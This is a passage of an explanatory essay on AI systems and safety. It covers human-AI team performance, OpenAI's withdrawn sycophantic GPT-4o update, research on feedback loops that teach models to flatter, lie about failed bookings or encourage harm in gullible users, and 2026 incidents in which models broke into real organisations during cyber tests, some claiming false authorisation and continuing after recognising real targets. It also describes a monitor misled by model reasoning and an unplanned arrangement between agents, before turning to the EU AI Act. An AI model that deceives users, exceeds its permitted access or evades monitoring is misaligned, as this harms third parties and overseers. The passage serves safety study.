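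| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
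| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but a person working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair did better on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, than on choices between fixed options, although the gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. In one experiment they describe, which used the same design for several tasks, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI again 73 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was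 right. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Results in the meta-analysis varied widely between experiments, most of which predate the chatbots people use now. The Oxford trial fits part of the pattern, since the models alone did better than the control group, and the people using them did worse than the models alone. But the chatbot users also did no better than the control group, which is worse than the average result in the meta-analysis. One reason may be that the control group could use search engines, so its members were not working unaided.

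A medical chatbot cannot work alone, because it depends on the person with the symptoms to describe them and to go to hospital if advised to. An AI that reads chest X-rays needs only the image, so letting it work alone might make sense if it is better than the person using it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

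## Feedback: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

The chatbots in the Oxford trial stayed the same however people responded to them, but users' reactions to a consumer product can become training data for the next version. This feedback changes the model itself, whereas clinicians' orders were inputs to the sepsis alarm while it was in use.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

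### What OpenAI changed

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

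OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

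OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.8 to one that flatters. Users' ratings give the correction 0.5 and the flattery 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, flattery earns more in total when

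0.8 + 0.9*w* > 1.0 + 0.5*w*,

that is, when *w* is above 0.5. The primary signal still prefers the correction, but it no longer decides the outcome. Several changes that each push slightly towards agreement could also tip the balance together when none would do so alone. OpenAI suspects something similar, because each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no weights or measurements. The company does not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered.

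### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, and OpenAI had not told its testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

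The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. The trial could have gone well even if the answers had become only more flattering, not more useful. The expert testers' judgement did not depend on users' ratings, so it deserved more weight than OpenAI gave it.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It also planned to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts more.

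### From ratings to the next model

Training on users' ratings creates a loop:

1. Users rate some of the answers they receive.
2. The developer turns those ratings into a reward.
3. Training on the reward changes the model.
4. The changed model influences what users come to expect and approve, and so how they rate its answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives a detailed example of the first three steps. Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers from its Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. They rarely gave them to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. When Meta gave this reward its heaviest weight, users sent 28 per cent more hearts in a live trial, but the model's helpfulness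 and safety scores fell in offline tests. When the training went too far, the model kept writing closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because goodbyes attract hearts.

The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and more overconfident. Such people might well rate a blunt answer lower, but this is an inference. The April update does not settle the matter either. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so four days was probably too short for ratings of the flattering version to be used in training another.

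*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another such feedback loop at Meta, across 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, conversations with each version helped to train the next. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on the public increased engagement. Meta took its main reward from trained annotators and used predictions of users' reactions only to help select training examples, which shows that a developer can weaken the link between users' ratings and the reward. But the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. Each trial also lasted only seven days, which is too short to show how months of use change people.

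### Why one version says little about the next

A test of one version can measure how often it flatters people now. What happens after more training depends on the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. For a given question, let *p* be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief, and *p*′ the probability after training. Their result implies that

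*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′) = *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Here *k* is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over answers that agree with the user, divided by its average over answers that correct the user. In this expression, *r* is an answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. If *k* is above 1, sycophancy increases.

Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20 per cent of the time. If *k* is 1.5 in every round of training, the figure rises to 27 per cent, then 36, then 46. If *k* is two-thirds, it falls to 14 per cent, then 10, then 7. A test of the first version gives 20 per cent in both cases. If the model changes what users approve of, *k* will change from round to round.

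A developer can learn more by testing the reward. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, so the average scores predicted the direction of change.

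Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that people reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves than when they judge somebody else's conversation. If this is true, thumbs-up ratings are a particularly risky source of reward, because they come from the person who asked.

### Users who are easy to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop for several rounds, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers trained the next version on the answers rated best and worst.

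In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

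Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 per cent did. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and still gave the others appropriate advice. Other differences between the groups were enough to produce the same effect, even when the text did not describe anyone as gullible.

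Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. The obvious remedies also worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from making them instead.

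This is early work on small models. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and did not test real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. The work shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

Later work suggests that targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in half of them. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model absolved 3 to 4 per cent more of the writers at fault.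 It still distinguished them from the blameless writers as well as before, but it absolved both groups more readily. Asking the model to be honest did not measurably reduce the effect. When the researchers stated users' wishes during training, the model mostly limited its approval to those who wanted it.

ChatGPT's excessive agreement in April seems closer to this general shift than to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. But a chatbot with memory of its users has more evidence of which ones want approval. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without changing the models. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

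### Would a sycophancy test have been enough?

A critic could reply that flattery is a trait of the model, and that OpenAI simply failed to test for it. Researchers had published sycophancy tests years before April 2025. Users noticed the change within days, so comparing the new version with the old one on a suitable test would probably have revealed it. This objection seems right about the April update, since OpenAI could have stopped the release without studying any users.

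Other evidence suggests that users' preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the answers people preferred in three datasets were only slightly more agreeable than the alternatives, often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

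*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Models trained only to predict text already deferred to a claim in the question, but the tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent until later training.

These studies are good evidence against blaming feedback for sycophancy in general. They are less relevant to why the April version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the one before it, because both versions had been through the early stages of training. Yang and colleagues also argue that blaming users' preferences hides the developers' decisions. That applies here, since users supplied the ratings but OpenAI decided how much weight to give them.

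It is also hard to know in advance which test to use. The standard tests missed the changes in the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues detected the change in theirs by scoring the writers at fault separately, and they recommend that developers also check and report the mix of users behind the reward. To look for targeting, a tester would need to know what distinguishes the users whose ratings reward bad advice.

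Testing every new version helps, but which versions are blocked depends on the standard. In the example where sycophancy rises from 20 to 46 per cent in three rounds, each step is smaller than 10 percentage points, so a rule that blocked only increases of 10 points or more would approve all three versions. A fixed ceiling of 30 per cent would stop the second.

Even a good test of every version would not show whether a year of using an agreeable chatbot changes what people approve of. To find out, a developer would have to follow the same users over time and measure more than their satisfaction, because users who have come to enjoy flattery may be very satisfied.

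## Test environments: evaluations that reached real organisations in 2026

OpenAI's tests of the April update missed a fault, but the tests harmed nobody. Testing a model that can act on a computer network is riskier. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

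### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where they could look. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, ran the environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

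The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Six of the runs had reached real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Models had therefore been reaching real systems for about half a year before anyone noticed. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

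The harm varied between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 copied data about a company's users and deleted an account. Code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms, and the model reached one firm's live database. An internal research model got into one company's systems. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private information.

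Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company during a test with Irregular and changed some of that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to Shepparton News. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Irregular told Semafor that it had no "current open issues". When competing developers use the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect all of their tests.

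### The test as a system

For the Claude that customers use, Irregular's environment is an enabling system, like the test bench in the pharmacy example. An analyst who took the released product as the system-of-interest would have left the environment outside the boundary. The analyst would also have examined a safer arrangement than the one tested, because released models come with classifiers that block prohibited security work. Anthropic had left the classifiers out of the tests to measure what the models could do. It later found that the classifiers on its newer products would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July.

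The test needed its own analysis as a system. Its stated purpose was to measure a model's abilities, and its elements were the model, the prompt, the harness, Irregular's machines, any monitoring, and the staff of both companies. One hazard of this whole system is that the model can act on computers whose owners have not agreed to take part.

In STPA terms, the testers had a wrong picture of the network and little feedback to correct it. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The model then got the same wrong picture from the prompt. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked the connection, as happened with the Milstar satellite's software, but Anthropic does not say whose job that was.

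The harm required both a mistaken connection to real systems and models that continued after reaching them. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed. Even with the connection open, the models would have done little damage if they had stopped when they first reached a real system.

However, the test sometimes made it harder for a model to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command for giving up failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. The internal research model began looking elsewhere after Irregular's set-up automatically shut down its target at the end of 24 hours.

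Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, rather than through a wrong connection. Sealing the network would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but that isn't possible for a test that needs the internet.

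### Whether the models recognised real targets

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which often described the systems they reached as part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. By then its researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and questioned the models at many points during those runs.

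| Model | How its reasoning described the systems it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, with rare doubts | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 (the run studied most closely) | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulated internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

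Opus 4.7 clearly recognised that its target was real, and its main error was about permission. When the researchers asked, it identified the target as real in 89 per cent of its answers, but in 75 per cent it also claimed to be authorised to be there. When they then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. In the unaltered replays it acted on the company's system 69 per cent of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

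The evidence on Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this at only about 1 per cent of its steps. In replays of one decision point, stronger evidence made the model more likely to say that the target might be real, raising the share from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

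Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, but this did not reliably change what it did. It is unclear whether it "knew" during the run that the system was real. Measurements of its internal activity gave some hints of doubt that did not appear in its written reasoning, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive.

The internal research model gave the most encouraging result in July, because it stopped once it recognised a real company. This looks partly like luck, since the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the replays that started from the moment of recognition. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten steps, it would take about 120 steps to reach an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is the case. But when the researchers added an instruction that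 the model could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

The models differed in what they got wrong and in what would stop them. But each faced a different exercise, so we can't rank them from the incidents alone. Mythos 5 did, however, also do worst when Anthropic put several models through a simulated version. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and that study relied heavily on language models to classify the answers.

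### Agents that nobody meant to combine

Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of a model. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's agents were meant to be separate, but they exchanged messages and formed an arrangement nobody had specified.

Such an arrangement clearly belongs in a safety analysis, even though it is not a system on a strict reading of the 2015 definition. Its elements interact, and organisation can arise without a designer, but nobody responsible for the agents stated a purpose for the combination. Anything the agents may have written to one another about their aims doesn't count, because a stated purpose is what the responsible people say a system is for.

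One solution is to use INCOSE's general definition, which does not mention purpose. The arrangement then counts as a system, but there is no standard for judging whether it has failed. The other is to keep the 2015 wording and draw the boundary around the whole test, which has a stated purpose. The arrangement is then an unplanned interaction between the test's elements, and the people who run the test are accountable for it. The second solution seems better for safety work.

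The engineering definition helps only if the analyst looks for interactions that nobody intended. A diagram based on the test's design would show no line between two agents that were supposed to be separate. The analyst has to ask what the agents share and whether one could leave something there for another to find, even if they never exchange messages. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and the model found traces in the company's systems that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

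### Changing the model

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and it trains its models on more tasks of this kind.

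In a later experiment, the researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with more of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of how far a model bends evidence to suit its task, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. This is a substantial improvement, but the scenarios were simulated and another model scored them. Anthropic's newer models still took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of runs in a simulated exercise designed to provoke them. They did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

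### Changing the facilities and the contracts

Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to check the configuration before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, and a monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

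Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated. An instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough, however, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

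Anthropic also advises partners to try out an environment at length before using it. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, if runs were independent, even a trial of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a harmful one. But four of the six came from a single exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one, so the risk in that exercise was presumably much higher. A tester would learn more from checking for such coincidences than from running more random trials.

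A monitor can have a weakness that appears only when it is combined with the model it monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads records after a run. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's written reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed that reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so a safeguard meant to be separate from the model repeated the model's mistake. Anthropic says its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

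### Staff and outside supervision

More staff would not necessarily have prevented the incidents. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams met their goals by early summer. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. The engineers had been protecting Anthropic's own systems, but the open connection was in Irregular's. Someone must also have the authority to decide when a model may run with fewer safeguards. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this in a letter to Meta's chief executive, questioning how the company authorises such tests.

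METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement allows METR to read records from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with it. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its November report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

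The terms of METR's other work for Anthropic affected what it could see and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR had access to much more for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up their AI development.

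That argument is somewhat persuasive about research methods, but much less so about who should have checked a network connection. As a federal agency, the NTSB could examine Uber's part in the Tempe crash, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is investigating.

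## Law: how the EU AI Act separates models from systems

Unlike METR, a regulator can demand access by law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access from developers of general-purpose models. The Act has one set of rules for these models and another for AI systems, so it has to separate the two. It also has to specify where the people who run a system belong.

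### A machine that turns inputs into outputs

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or other outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

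The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), which do not bind the courts, take "machine" to cover both hardware and software. A system is autonomous enough to meet the definition if it can produce an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly. The pharmacy's drafting tool would therefore meet this condition, even though a pharmacist has to approve each draft. A system must also be able to infer, because this ability separates AI from software that only follows rules people have written.

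This condition leaves the status of the first Epic sepsis alarm unclear. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and give logistic regression as an example of such a method. The alarm was a logistic regression, but it learned its weights from patients' records and predicted an illness, which sounds like the machine learning that the Act is meant to cover. The engineering definition avoids this difficulty, because the alarm, the records and the staff form a system whatever mathematics the alarm uses.

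Other official definitions are similar. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted nearly the same wording as the Act in 2023. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, describes an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs for a given set of objectives. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms, describes an engineered system that generates outputs for objectives defined by humans. The EU and OECD definitions also allow implicit objectives. These may arise from a system's training data, and the Commission thinks people can deduce them from its behaviour. Pleasing the user could count as an implicit objective of the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, although nobody at OpenAI set out to make it flatter people.

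The engineering definition starts with interacting elements, which can include people, and requires a purpose for the whole. The AI definitions start with something that turns inputs into outputs. They do not expressly exclude people, but the EU Act treats the people who run a system as separate from it. It defines a *deployer* as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the pharmacy example, the supplier is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the pharmacist works for the deployer. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but for providers, deployers, importers and several others.)

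The Act draws the same narrow boundary as in the pharmacy example and gives duties to some of those outside it. A narrow boundary makes sense for a law because an authority can order a supplier to change its product, but cannot certify that a pharmacist the supplier has never met will pay attention. However, an assessment made before the sale cannot show how well the tool and that pharmacist work together.

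### The purpose that counts in law

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose is therefore a documented one, like the "stated" purpose in the 2015 engineering standard. The Act makes the provider responsible for stating it, while the engineering definition leaves open who does.

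The European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its internal objectives. For example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. The Commission adds that achieving the purpose also depends on the data, the instructions and the wider workflow, which is close to the engineers' view.

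Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the pharmacy tool's instructions require the pharmacist to read every draft, the supplier should consider what happens when a busy pharmacist only glances at some drafts.

### When a model becomes a system

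The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. A general-purpose AI *system*, such as a chatbot, is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission expects an AI agent to be a system in most cases because it usually has some form of interface, and applies the rules for both models and systems to it. A model with a harness is therefore usually an AI system in law, though an engineer might also count the people who supervise it as part of the system.

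The European Commission published separate guidance on models, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic calculations computers perform) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of computation as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The FAQ allows exceptions both above and below the threshold because classification depends on how general the model is.

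The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, it excludes the internal research model that broke into a real company during Anthropic's tests, at least unless Anthropic releases it.

### Duties that follow the purpose

The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The strictest duties for lawful systems apply to high-risk ones, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with listed uses in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and policing. The second is systems that are either certain products covered by EU safety laws or safety components in those products.

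Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The design must help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, a problem familiar from the Tempe crash. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system in use and assign competent people to oversee it. The provider must also collect information on the system's performance after sale. In STPA terms, this should create a feedback path from the deployer to the provider.

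The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. The second test would not cover the pharmacy's stale record, because nothing there failed or malfunctioned. But few dangerous tools would escape the rules on this ground alone, since most can also malfunction.

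### Duties that follow the model

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build systems with them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, based partly on how many users it has and which tools it can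 access. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The training-compute presumption is easy to check before anyone has built a product. But training compute stays the same when a customer gives the model access to a bank account or a hospital's records, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular use is.

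The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, is meant to help providers meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Under its safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, providers should consider the software around the model as far as they can foresee it. They should test the model with tools and a harness like those they expect it to be used with. They should also treat tool access, the level of human oversight and how they release the model as possible sources of risk, and keep monitoring the model after release.

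A developer that follows the Code therefore has to consider more than the model's weights, but it does not have to inspect every customer's arrangements. The Code concentrates on severe, large-scale harm, and unfair treatment of job applicants is not among the four risks it always requires developers to assess. Those risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

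### One model, a recipe assistant and a hiring tool

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A supermarket uses it to build an assistant that suggests recipes to shoppers. A recruitment firm uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to an employer. The table shows the main duties once all the rules apply.

| Who | For the recipe assistant | For the ranking tool |
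|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model and gives the supermarket information about it; also assesses systemic risks if the model has them | Does the same, and signs a written agreement with the recruitment firm about information and technical help |
| Company that builds the product | Tells shoppers they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and marks generated content | Manages risks, checks data, designs for human oversight, assesses the tool against the rules and monitors it after sale |
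| Whoever uses the product | Has no duties as a deployer when cooking at home | Follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the tool, keeps its logs and tells applicants about it |

The ranking tool is high-risk because the Act's list includes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as a tool that ranks applicants by their personal qualities would.

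The recipe assistant is not on the list, even though it could give fatal advice, such as telling a shopper to store garlic in oil at room temperature, which can cause botulism. The AI Act's risk categories depend mainly on intended use, so a dangerous answer does not make a cooking product high-risk. The Act therefore does not require the supermarket to carry out the high-risk assessment, though other laws on product safety and liability may apply.

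Which authority supervises a system also depends on who built the system and its model. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If the developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the tool. If a separate recruitment firm sold the tool, a national authority would oversee it and the Commission would oversee the model. A single supervisor could more easily see how a weakness in the model affected the ranking, but the employer who acts on that ranking normally answers to a national authority in either case.

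### When the customer changes the purpose

Suppose the employer pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, instead of buying the ranking tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The employer would then have the duties that the recruitment firm would have had, as well as its own duties as deployer.

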